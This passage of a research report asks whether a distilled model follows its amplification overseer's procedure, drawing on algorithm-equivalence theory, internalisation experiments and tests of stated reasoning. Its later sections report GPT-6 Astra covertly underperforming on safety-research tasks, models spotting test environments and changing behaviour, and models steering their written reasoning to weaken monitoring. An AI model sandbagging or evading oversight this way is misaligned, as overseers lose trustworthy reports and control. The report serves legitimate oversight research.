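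So we can't match the distilled model to the whole overseer by comparing weights, activations or Jacobians, but we could still match the steps they take. Whether that is enough to call the two mechanisms the same depends on what "same" means for systems with so little physically in common.

### What "same procedure" can mean

The vision scientist David Marr argued that we have to understand the nervous system at several nearly independent levels. His 1976 working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, lists four: the nature of the computation, the algorithm that carries it out, the commitment of that algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the hardware. Most people now use a three-level version that leaves out the commitment to mechanisms.

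A cash register illustrates the three levels. At the top level, it does addition, because addition is the right way to combine prices. At the middle level, it represents numbers as decimal digits and adds them from right to left, carrying as needed. At the bottom level, it consists of gears or transistors. A child with a pencil may use the same digits and carrying method, so the child and the machine can share an algorithm although they have no physical parts in common.

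We can describe the overseer in the same way. At the top level, it finds the sum of f over the matching strings. At the middle level, it splits the pattern at the first star, gets two sums and adds them. At the bottom level, it consists of a brain or some code, and a network that runs twice. The distilled model shares the top level if it has learned the task, but it plainly doesn't share the bottom one. The open question is whether it shares the middle level, which Millière and Buckner identify as the target of mechanistic interpretability.

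Pylyshyn calls the two sides of this contrast weak and strong equivalence. A theory of how someone solves a problem is weakly equivalent to the person if it gets only the inputs and outputs right, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the algorithm the person uses. The distinction is older than Pylyshyn's book, since philosophers were arguing about Jerry Fodor's version of it in 1973. Behavioural agreement is weak equivalence, and mechanistic faithfulness, if it is possible here at all, has to be strong equivalence.

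By Buller's more exact definition, two procedures are strongly equivalent if they give the same outputs and we can pair each intermediate state of one with exactly one state of the other, so that whenever the first procedure goes from one state to the next, the second goes between the paired states.

Whether two procedures can be paired depends on what information the pairing rule may use. Suppose we try to pair S0, the sum over the first half, with T0, the sum over strings that end in 0. For the f in the earlier table, S0 is 2 and T0 is −1. For a function that equals 1 on 000100 and 000110 and 0 everywhere else, S0 and T0 are both 2. No rule that uses only S0 can give the right T0 in both cases, so the two ways of splitting count as different procedures, as they should. But if the rule may also use the table of f, it can compute T0 from scratch. The pairing then succeeds for any two procedures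 that give the same answers in the same number of steps, so strong equivalence adds almost nothing to that condition.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) addresses which pairings to allow. It explains what it takes for a brain or a machine to carry out an algorithm in terms of causal abstraction, which requires changes to the physical system to have the same effects as changes to the matching parts of the algorithm. It also connects the choice of pairing to a familiar idea in philosophy, that an internal state represents something because of its causes and effects. For the wildcard network, this would mean that an activation counts as S0 if it depends on the eight values in the first half and no others, and if raising it by one raises the answer by one. A note on H's desk or a group of units in a network could pass that test.

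### Choosing a level

A more basic objection is that two systems follow the same procedure only relative to a level of description. Pylyshyn says there is no neutral way to describe a mental process, because every algorithm takes some set of basic operations for granted. We can't say whether two systems take the same steps until we decide what counts as a single step.

*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) illustrates this with Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. One version uses remainders. Given 21 and 6, it divides 21 by 6 and gets remainder 3, then divides 6 by 3 and gets remainder 0, so the answer is 3. Another version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. It reduces 21 to 15, then 9, then 3, and then reduces 6 to 3. If division is a basic operation, the first version takes two steps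 and the second takes four, and they look like different algorithms. But on a very simple machine, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, and the difference disappears.

Blass and colleagues conclude that no precise definition captures what people mean by "the same algorithm", and that the answer can depend on what someone wants the algorithm for. They give examples where a series of tiny changes turns one algorithm into a very different one, with no obvious point at which it stops being the same. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* treats drawing a line as more feasible, but allows that people will draw it in different places. At one extreme every program is its own algorithm, and at the other any two programs with the same outputs are the same algorithm. A newer paper, also called *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), replaces the yes-or-no answer with a measure of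 how far apart two programs are, based on the chains of changes that turn one into the other without affecting what they compute.

This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the question has a definite answer once we fix a level. If the steps are "find the sum for each half" and "add them", a wildcard network either does this or it doesn't, and an intervention can help settle which. The overseer's messages already divide the work into steps, which gives us one possible level, whereas researchers who study brains have to guess where one step ends and the next begins.

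The messages may divide the work into steps that are too large or too small to be helpful. Pylyshyn quotes a warning about this from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had people think aloud to study how they solve problems. If the steps in a description are too large, the essential problem-solving may happen inside one of them, and the description will be true but superficial. If the steps are too small, each one looks arbitrary because the reason for it lies in a larger plan.

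The bigger risk for the overseer is that its steps are too large. In the wildcard sum, H does only one of the fifteen additions, and X's two calls cover the rest. Suppose a distilled model computes S0 and S1 and adds them, as the overseer does. It has matched the overseer's only visible addition, but it could still find S0 by any method. We could then compare how it finds S0 with a separate run in which the overseer splits `00*1**`, and do the same for the quarters, but each comparison would need its own transcript and its own evidence from inside the model. On realistic questions, the hidden share of the work probably grows during training, because H can leave more to X as X improves.

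## Does a distilled model keep the procedure it was trained on?

The distilled model trains only on questions and final answers, so it may not use the same steps as the overseer, even if we can compare the two step by step. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes the same problem in models that learn from feedback on their final answers. Several chains of steps can lead to a correct answer, and the feedback doesn't show which steps produced it.

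### Why the overseer's steps may disappear

Christiano and colleagues did not expect X to mirror the overseer's steps, and described the decomposition as "discarded as an artifact of training". They thought X might instead learn heuristics that treat the problem as a whole, and that this freedom was important for making the method widely useful. People can often divide an interesting problem into easier parts, but solving the parts separately can be much less efficient than considering the whole problem.

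The permutation task shows how a distilled model, X, could reach the right answer without following the overseer's procedure. A permutation is a rule that rearranges 64 items, and a question might ask where item x ends up after 63 applications of the rule. The overseer asks X where x ends up after 31 applications, asks where that place leads after another 31, and then applies the rule once more itself. Working through the whole tree this way would take 63 lookups, one after another. But X is given the entire rule, so it could find that x returns to its starting place after every 7 applications. Since 63 is 9 × 7, the answer is x itself.

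Christiano and colleagues require only that the overseer's way of splitting a question helps somewhat. If ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one copy, X can still learn from them. Designers can therefore choose a split because H can carry it out, even if it is inefficient. A network that copied such a split faithfully would copy the inefficiency too.

All of this was a prediction, since the 2018 experiments measured only accuracy. The evidence comes from other experiments, in which a network learns to do in one step what it or another system first did in many.

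### Taking the written steps away

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, studied networks that first write out every step of a calculation and then learn to do without them. They call this internalisation and define it using two systems. The slow system consults a network, perhaps many times, and the fast system is the same network with different weights. The fast system internalises the slow one if

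1. it gives the same output on every input, and
2. it takes less time on every input.

The wildcard overseer fits this definition if code takes the place of H. The slow system is the code together with an earlier version of X, and the fast system is X after further training. The definition doesn't require the two to take the same steps, so internalisation requires only that the fast system behave like the slow one and run faster. Tsilivis and colleagues also give a looser version, which requires only that the two systems have nearly the same average error on a particular kind of input. Two systems could meet that condition while making mistakes on different inputs.

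In the main experiment, a network had to keep a running total on a small clock. On a five-hour clock, the inputs 3, 4 and 2 give totals of 3, 2 and 4, because 3 + 4 = 7 wraps around to 2. The sequences had 15, 20 or 25 inputs. The network was a transformer, the standard design for language models, with only four layers.

Networks trained on only the final total failed to learn the task. (The 2018 networks did learn from final answers, but on other tasks, and they started with small problems.) Networks trained on every running total learned it easily. The third method started with every running total and removed them one at a time, earliest first, until only the final one remained. With 25 inputs, this took 25 stages of 2,000 training updates each.

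Nearly every run of the third method either reached high accuracy or did no better than guessing, so the researchers counted how many of 30 runs passed 95% accuracy. The method often worked, and in a comparison on clocks of three, five and seven hours, it succeeded in about a third of runs. No run succeeded when the latest totals were removed first.

A network could keep the written procedure by computing each step in its own layer, but four layers are too few for 25 steps, and even some one-layer networks succeeded. The researchers also compared networks of about the same total size on a seven-hour clock with 25 inputs. At 20 million parameters, for example, the networks had 4 layers of width 4,096, 10 layers of width 1,024, or 25 layers of width 512. Extra width helped more than extra depth at all three sizes tested. The 25-layer networks had one layer per step but did not do well.

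This is indirect evidence against one layer per step. The researchers inferred the procedure by seeing which networks succeeded, and a deep, narrow network may simply be harder to train. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies of language models that found contrary evidence. When a model answers a question that needs two facts, such as the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands, early layers tend to identify the country and later layers use it. Some tasks also seem to need a minimum number of layers. So networks do sometimes work through steps in order, and the clock may be a task that doesn't require it.

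The clock allows much faster methods, because the order of the additions doesn't matter. A network can add the inputs in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing 25 inputs in five rounds. It can also add everything at once and take the remainder at the end.

A network may have other methods available for some clocks. Tsilivis and colleagues found that clocks with a prime number of hours were the hardest to internalise, so 13 and 17 were harder than 14, 15 and 16. They point out that a network can represent a 15-hour clock compactly by combining a three-hour clock and a five-hour clock, since the two readings together determine the total. The written steps don't use these smaller clocks, so a network that worked this way would have found a new procedure. This explanation is incomplete, because a 16-hour clock was still easier than a 17-hour one, even though 16 has only one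 prime factor and so can't be split this way.

### When a different procedure gives different answers

The internalised networks were faster but less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. In training, every input from 0 to n − 1 was equally likely on an n-hour clock. The researchers then tested the networks on sequences with mostly large inputs. Networks that wrote out every total did almost as well as before, but those that had internalised the steps were far less likely to exceed 95% accuracy. In the runs shown for three-hour and four-hour clocks, their accuracy on these sequences fell steadily as the researchers removed more steps. Extra layers helped on a two-hour clock, but not on clocks of three or five hours.

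Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that taking the remainder causes the problem. Suppose a network working on a five-hour clock adds all 25 inputs and then takes the remainder. The sum averages 50 in training, where it usually falls between 36 and 64, but 80 in the shifted test. Fewer than one training sequence in 50,000 has a sum that large, so the network would see such sums only a few times in the last stage of training. A network that writes out each total avoids this problem because it only ever adds two numbers from 0 to 4, and it has seen every such pair many times.

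The two procedures agree on ordinary sequences but can give different answers on others, as the capped counter did in the wildcard sum. But a change of procedure doesn't have to cause errors. Tsilivis and colleagues also proved a result about parity, which is whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The written steps give the parity of the first selected bit, then of the first two, and so on. If the selected bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, the steps are odd, odd, even, odd. A simplified one-layer transformer learns these steps, and as they are removed, it learns to add up all the selected bits and check whether the sum, here 3, is odd. With high probability over the training data, the finished network is right on every possible input.

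The parity network takes different steps from the ones it was trained on, but its outputs match those of the original procedure on every input. The researchers think it avoids the clock networks' problem mainly because they built the odd-or-even check into it by hand, while the clock networks had to learn to take a remainder. If they are right, the problem arises when a network learns part of the new procedure from too narrow a range of examples.

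Some shortcuts, such as adding the clock inputs in pairs, always give the right answer, but others depend on a regularity in the training data and fail without it. Pan and colleagues describe language models that did arithmetic as if the order of the numbers never mattered. That works for 5 + 2 but not for 5 − 2, and the models' accuracy fell sharply when researchers shuffled the statements in each problem. In another study that Pan and colleagues cite, performance on questions that needed two facts fell by nearly a factor of three once researchers removed the questions that a model could answer by linking the first item directly to the answer.

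We should therefore expect the distilled model to use a different procedure from the overseer's, and finding one isn't evidence of a fault. Knowing the procedure does suggest where to look for faults, because each method has its own weak points. A network that adds up all sixteen values in the wildcard sum could go wrong on unusually large totals, while one that splits the pattern could go wrong if either half is unfamiliar. Errors can also accumulate in a model that keeps the overseer's steps. If each of 25 steps is right 99% of the time and mistakes never cancel out, the final answer is right only about 78% of the time.

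### What survives training on the steps

Designers could respond by training the distilled model on the overseer's steps, which the transcript already contains, as well as its answers. The clock results suggest that this may not be enough, since those networks trained on every step and later lost them. But that training method deliberately removes the steps, and a method that doesn't might preserve more of the procedure.

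*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) examines the internals of a network trained this way. The method, CODI, trains one network in two modes. In teacher mode, the network writes out every intermediate value and then the answer. In student mode, it produces six hidden "thoughts", lists of numbers that it feeds back into itself in place of words, and then writes only the answer. Training also pushes the student's activations just before the answer towards the teacher's.

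The task was a chain of multiplications on a 50-hour clock. Each new value is the previous value times the next input, plus 1:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first value is 6. Then 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. A network that follows the written procedure has to compute the 5 before the 21.

With two steps like this, the network kept the procedure it was trained on. Liang and Pan could read the intermediate value from the activations at all six thoughts. To find out whether the network used it, they patched activations between sequences with the same last input but different intermediate values. When they did this just before the first thought, the network switched to the other sequence's answer 90% of the time. At the first thought it switched 80% of the time, at the second 72%, and at the fifth only 0.5%, although the value was still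 readable there. The last input took a separate route, directly to the position where the network answers.

With three steps, both intermediate values were readable in most runs. With four or more steps, only the last one or two were readable, even in chains of 31 steps. On the longest chains, giving the network up to 20 thoughts or up to seven layers did not reliably make the earlier values readable.

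The clock helps to explain this. On a 50-hour clock, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 can only give 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41. Ten starting values lead to each of these, so the step erases most of the differences left by earlier inputs. More than half of the possible inputs erase something, so the network can often do well by tracking only the last part of the chain. On a 41-hour clock, multiplication never merges two values, because 41 is prime. Every earlier input still matters, and on this clock Liang and Pan could no longer read even the last intermediate value.

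The next table gives accuracy on sequences of up to 32 inputs. The second column counts the inputs that merge different values.

| Hours on the clock | Inputs that merge values | Writes every step | Hidden thoughts | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 0 of 40 | 100% | 9% | 5% |
| 43 (prime) | 0 of 42 | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| 46 | 23 of 45 | 94% | 17% | 6% |
| 48 | 31 of 47 | 100% | 91% | 46% |
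| 49 | 6 of 48 | 100% | 20% | 9% |
| 50 | 29 of 49 | 100% | 44% | 26% |

How much information the task discards by merging values seems to matter more than whether the number of hours on the clock is prime. The number 49 is composite, but few inputs on a 49-hour clock merge any values, and accuracy is low. On a 46-hour clock, about half the inputs merge values, but nearly all of those merge them only in pairs, and accuracy is also low. Liang and Pan found a similar pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with lookup tables and varied how many of the tables merged values. In that version, the network still kept every intermediate value at four steps, so four steps is not a general limit.

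The low accuracies also limit what we can conclude. A network that is right 9% of the time has mostly failed to learn the task, so we would expect its intermediate values to be missing. Even on the 50-hour clock, it was right less than half the time on these sequences. The short chains, where the network kept the steps, are better evidence about a distilled model that works.

Liang and Pan tested whether training on the written steps caused the intermediate values to survive in the network. Using 31-step chains, they removed parts of the training. The last intermediate values were still there without the pressure to match the teacher's activations, but they were no longer reliably readable when the training on written steps was also removed. So training on the written steps did affect the network's internals.

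But they also trained an ordinary three-layer transformer on answers alone, with no hidden thoughts, and on a five-step version of the task every intermediate value was readable in order. That is more of the procedure than the CODI network kept on long chains. A five-layer network trained the same way showed almost none of the values. Training on answers can produce the step-by-step procedure, but a small change in the design can remove it. The comparison shows only that the values were readable, not that the network used them.

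### Distilling a group into one model

Clock arithmetic is very different from the work of an overseer who coordinates several calls to a model. A group of language models discussing a problem is a closer case. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of one model debate a question for up to three rounds. Each copy wrote a solution, read the others' solutions and revised its own. The researchers then trained a single smaller model on solutions from the debates that reached the correct answer, giving priority to those in which a copy had corrected its own mistake.

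They tried three ways of training on this reasoning. In the first, the student imitated the solutions. In the second, it was given several different solutions to the same problem. In the third, a separate model learned to score individual steps, and the student was trained to earn high scores. They also trained students on correct answers alone.

The table shows accuracy before training, after training on answers, and after training with step scores. The maths questions come from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the medical ones from MedMCQA, a set of exam questions. In each case, the student trained on the same kind of question it was tested on. The debating models were copies of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model.

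| Student | Maths: before | Answers only | Step scores | Medicine: before | Answers only | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 81.4% | 89.1% | 59.7% | 63.0% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3% | 63.6% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 60.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 51.1% | 56.6% | 63.1% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 59.6% | 70.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9% | 37.9% | 42.8% | 32.2% | 38.9% | 34.4% |

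In maths, training on answers made four of the five students worse, and training with step scores made all five better, though usually by less than two points. In medicine, training on answers helped every student. It clearly beat training with step scores for three of them and came within half a point of it for the other two. This makes sense if the medical questions mostly test knowledge, because students would then have few steps to learn.

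The comparison differs somewhat from the one we need for the overseer. The answers-only students trained on the correct answers supplied with each question set, not on the group's answers. The students trained on reasoning could also write out their reasoning during the test, which gives a model more computation. Their advantage in maths may come from writing the steps, whatever procedure they follow internally.

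Luo and colleagues tried to measure whether the reasoning itself had improved. Another language model scored the students' written solutions, and the score for checking intermediate results rose from 2.4 before training to 4.1 after training with step scores. They report that training with step scores ranked highest on every measure of reasoning quality. In their figures, however, training on several different solutions scored higher for breaking a problem into steps and for locating errors.

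The study includes no analysis of activations, so it doesn't show whether a student's internals resemble the debate. The student's written output does have a different structure. In one example, five models each work out that a girl has 27 coloured eggs, and the student writes a single four-step solution. The students trained on individual solutions taken from the debates, so we shouldn't expect them to reproduce the exchange between the debaters. A model distilled from the overseer could likewise learn to write good sub-answers without learning how H chose the questions.

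### Keeping the steps when the model runs

Across these experiments, training on steps helps most reliably when the model keeps writing them out. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Under certain assumptions, if a model writes out its steps, its error on a complex, unfamiliar task is at most a constant times the sum of its errors on the individual steps, which it saw in training. The constant doesn't grow with the number of steps. This guarantee doesn't cover a model that has learned to answer in a single pass, because it may no longer carry out the steps separately.

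Tsilivis and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of examples, some with every clock total written out and some with few or none, and added a marker for how long the answer should be. The network could then answer directly or write out all the totals, and it did better on shifted inputs when it wrote them out. The networks that had gradually lost their steps didn't recover in this way.

Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee that a model relies on them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) tested this by planting shortcuts in the training data. In one case, a value deep inside the written steps always equalled the final answer. In tests where the two no longer matched, models trained on the full written steps often copied the value anyway. Recursive models were much more stable because they see only the sub-problem they are working on, so they couldn't see the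 planted value to copy it. The amplified overseer has some of the same protection, because each copy of X sees only its own sub-question.

For the wildcard sum, designers could train X to write S0 and S1 before the total. Every answer would then show the first split, but not how X finds S0. Showing the next level would mean writing four more sums, and the level after that eight more, so X would gradually redo the work that distillation was meant to save. Designers could instead train particular activations to hold S0 and S1, which would keep the split inside a single pass, but none of these experiments tested that.

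## What can outputs and stated reasoning show?

Looking inside a model takes a lot of work, so researchers should learn something from it that they couldn't learn more easily from outside. From outside, they can compare the distilled model's answers with the overseer's and ask the model to write out how it reached its own.

### How far agreement goes

Suppose researchers draw n questions at random, ask both the overseer and X each one, and find no disagreements. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 3,000 questions, the limit is 0.1%. One disagreement would raise it to about 0.16%.

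Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases doesn't prove the drug is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for them. Similarly, if H skims two plans for a transit system and marks them as equivalent because they sound alike, a count of zero disagreements means very little.

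Even with a limit of 0.1%, a model that answers a million questions could differ from the overseer on 1,000 of them. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million runs of the overseer. If each run took ten minutes of H's time, that would be about 250 years of full-time work.

The bigger problem is that the limit only covers questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. The network from earlier, whose counter can't go past 8, is wrong on `0**1**` whenever f equals 1 on nine or more of the sixteen matching strings. Each value can be −1, 0 or 1, and about 5% of the 3¹⁶ ways of choosing the sixteen values include that many 1s, so a random sample of 3,000 functions would almost certainly reveal the error. But if every test function had at most eight non-zero values on those strings, the network would pass any number of tests.

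The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way on test questions as on any others. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on OpenAI's methods for testing its models, describes more capable models detecting that a test environment is artificial and changing their behaviour in response.

### Direct and amplified answers

Iterated amplification offers a check that works even when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers ask the distilled model X a question directly, then have a human H answer it with the help of copies of X. In the ideal limit, HCH, the two answers would always match. In a real system, a mismatch could mean that X hasn't learned what its amplified version can work out, that a sub-answer was wrong, or that H made a mistake. Training pushes the two answers to match on the questions X trains on, so the check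 is informative only on new questions.

The table below shows how it works on two faulty wildcard networks. One has the capped counter, and the other always reads f(000101) as 0. The third row uses the function from this report's first table, where f(000101) is 1 and the correct total is 2.

| Fault | Question | Direct answer | Amplified answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter stops at 8 | `0**1**`, with f equal to 1 everywhere | 8 | 16 | 16 |
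| Counter stops at 8 | `******`, with f equal to 1 everywhere | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Misreads one value | `0**1**` | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Misreads one value | `000101` | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, each half has only eight strings, so the counter works and the overseer gets the right total. In the second row, each half has 32 strings and X answers 8 for both. The mismatch still reveals a fault, but the amplified answer is wrong as well.

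The misreading is harder to catch. It makes X's totals for the whole pattern and for one of the halves each one too low, so the whole still equals the sum of the halves. The error shows only when the question is about the string 000101 itself, because then the overseer looks up the value instead of asking X. If X agreed with the overseer on all 31 patterns in the tree, from `0**1**` down to the sixteen single strings, its total would have to be right. But even if X disagreed on only 0.1% of patterns drawn evenly from such trees, up to 3.1% of the trees could contain a disagreement.

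Breaking a question about a transit system into smaller questions may never lead to ones whose answers anyone can look up. People may also disagree about the answer. If two people using the same model recommend different plans one time in ten, even a perfect copy of one of them would disagree with the other that often. Researchers would therefore need to measure how often the overseer's own answers differ before judging how well the distilled model matches it.

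### Editing the question

Researchers can learn more from a question by changing part of it and checking whether the model's answer changes as the overseer's would. Suppose f equals 1 on eight of the matching strings and 0 on the rest, and researchers change one of the zeros to 1. The overseer's answer rises from 8 to 9, but the network with the capped counter still answers 8. Researchers have to think of the right edit, but a single one can expose a fault that thousands of ordinary questions would miss.

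*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automates this kind of search. CHIVE samples 30 responses from a language model to each of many thousands of prompts, and a second model looks for odd behaviour in them. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each oddity, each time editing the prompt, sampling new responses and measuring how often the behaviour now occurs. Another model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

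In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. Gemma seems to have relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic.

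To compare a distilled model with the overseer, researchers would have to run each edit on both. For the transit question, they might swap the names of the two firms that drew up the plans. If the overseer's recommendation stays the same and the model's changes, the model is using something that the overseer ignores. CHIVE's thresholds could serve as a starting point. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points and as having no effect if it moved by 15 points or less. They left out the cases in between.

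Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether looking inside a model helps to predict the effects of edits. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials, Claude could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: one answers questions about them, another describes them in words, and the third breaks them down into labelled features. None of the tools made Claude's predictions better than reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. The tool that describes activations in words identified this causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

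This result is discouraging for methods that only read activations. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were simple, and that tools might do better on more sophisticated ones. They also excluded activation patching and other interventions, because these could come close to running the experiment itself, so the result provides little evidence about the causal tests that a comparison of procedures would need.

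### Asking the model for its steps

Changing how a task is framed can reveal things that a model's written reasoning leaves out. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, framing some as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results: Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. OpenAI's staff had first noticed the underperformance in ordinary work, and in most of those sessions the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse.

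That was a question about why a model behaved as it did. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) calls this influence and distinguishes it from process, the steps a model took to reach an answer. Comparing a model with the overseer is mostly about process. Researchers could ask X to write out its sub-questions and sub-answers, then compare them with the transcript.

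Psychology has a precedent. Around 1960, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a student think aloud while turning one logical expression into another, then compared the transcript with the steps their program, the General Problem Solver, took on the same problem. The student and the program often pursued the same goals and chose the same rules. But at one point the program applied a rule to its latest expression, while the student went back and corrected an earlier step. The program had no equivalent of going back, so the comparison showed exactly where it failed as a theory of the student's thinking.

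Newell and Simon knew what their program had done, but the student's report was doubtful evidence. With a distilled model, the doubt is mostly about the model's account of itself, since the transcript records the messages that H and X actually exchanged.

People's accounts of their own reasons can be wrong. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and 40% chose the pair on the far right while only 12% chose the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of what would cause it, much as an observer would.

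For the overseer, this objection applies to any reasoning H doesn't write down. H might report choosing a plan because it was cheaper, when the real reason was that it came first in the list. But the transcript records the sub-questions H asked and the answers H read, so that part doesn't depend on H's self-knowledge.

### Why the model's account is weaker evidence

A distilled model has a special problem here, because its training taught it to answer without writing any steps. If we then ask for steps, it may already be able to produce the answer, and the steps could be a plausible story written to fit. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, call this post-hoc reasoning and propose a score for whether a model needs its written steps. Let p be the probability that the model gives its answer after writing the steps, and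 q the probability that it gives the same answer when told not to write any. The score is

(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the score is 0.91, so the written steps matter a lot. If both are 0.9, the score is 0. A distilled model that has learned its task well should score near 0 on familiar questions, since it was trained to answer directly. It would score higher on harder questions, where it needs the steps. But those steps show how the model works when it writes them out, and users will mostly rely on the answers it gives in a single pass.

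Ordinary language models are moving in the same direction. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee these models are weakening. The full study by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes.

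In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model is better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. They also found that reinforcement learning, or training on text written by other models, can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

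This control matters for the comparison because researchers would be asking for particular kinds of steps. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026) reports OpenAI's measurements on reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens. When told to change its reasoning, Astra complied about 61% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol about 16%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking less than 2%. A model with this ability could write out the overseer's steps just because it was asked to, without intending to mislead.

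Written reasoning may still be useful evidence. Wang, Low and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, models with more control over their reasoning did no better at avoiding monitors in some tests. AISI found that models struggle to sustain that control over tens of thousands of words. It still considers monitoring useful, especially when a task requires long reasoning.

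### When the steps and the answer don't fit

We can sometimes show that a model didn't follow its stated steps, even if we can't confirm that it did. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) did this with language models playing poker. The models had to state their chance of winning, the chance they needed to break even, the rule for deciding, and their decision. Wang then checked whether the decision followed from the rule and whether the model acted on the decision.

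The models nearly always did what they said they would. The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead used a simple program to extract the decision from free text, the apparent contradiction rate for Haiku was 26.4%, because the text mentioned several possible moves and the program often picked the wrong one. Anyone comparing a model's steps with a transcript should therefore ask for each step in a labelled field.

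The decisions were less consistent with the reasoning. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even chance at 16.7%. Its stated rule was to raise if its chance of winning was more than 5 points above break-even, but it called, describing the hand as marginal. About a third of Haiku's classifiable errors were of this kind, compared with 8% of DeepSeek's, and 99.5% of Haiku's were on the cautious side. A new instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate of these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Researchers could therefore tell from the text alone that something other than the stated rule was affecting Haiku's decisions.

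The same check works on the wildcard sum. If a model writes S0 = 2 and S1 = 0 and then gives a total of 3, it can't have got the total by adding those two numbers correctly. If it gives 2, the steps fit the answer, but they would also fit if the model had found the answer first and written the steps afterwards.

Training might make models' accounts of their own behaviour more reliable. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour, using the measured results as the correct answers. The models' predictions improved on new behaviours. They also improved on a different test, in which the models predicted whether removing a hint from the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, would change their answer. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and more mixed results.

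But even if a model predicts the effect of every edit, its predictions may not show which procedure it uses. A wildcard network could add up all sixteen values at once and separately learn to write out S0 and S1 on request. It would agree with the overseer on every possible f. Its direct and amplified answers would match, its total would change by the right amount whenever someone edited a value, and its written steps would be the same as the transcript's. A network that actually adds S0 and S1 would produce the same evidence. To tell the two apart, researchers have to intervene inside the network while it answers directly, for example by activation patching.

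## Can the overseer's transcript serve as the algorithm to compare against?

Researchers can learn from patching an activation only if they know what output to expect. The overseer's transcript can help because it lists the sub-answers that went into the final answer. Even if the overseer has no weights, researchers can treat these sub-answers as the variables of a small algorithm and check whether some of the distilled model's activations play the same roles.

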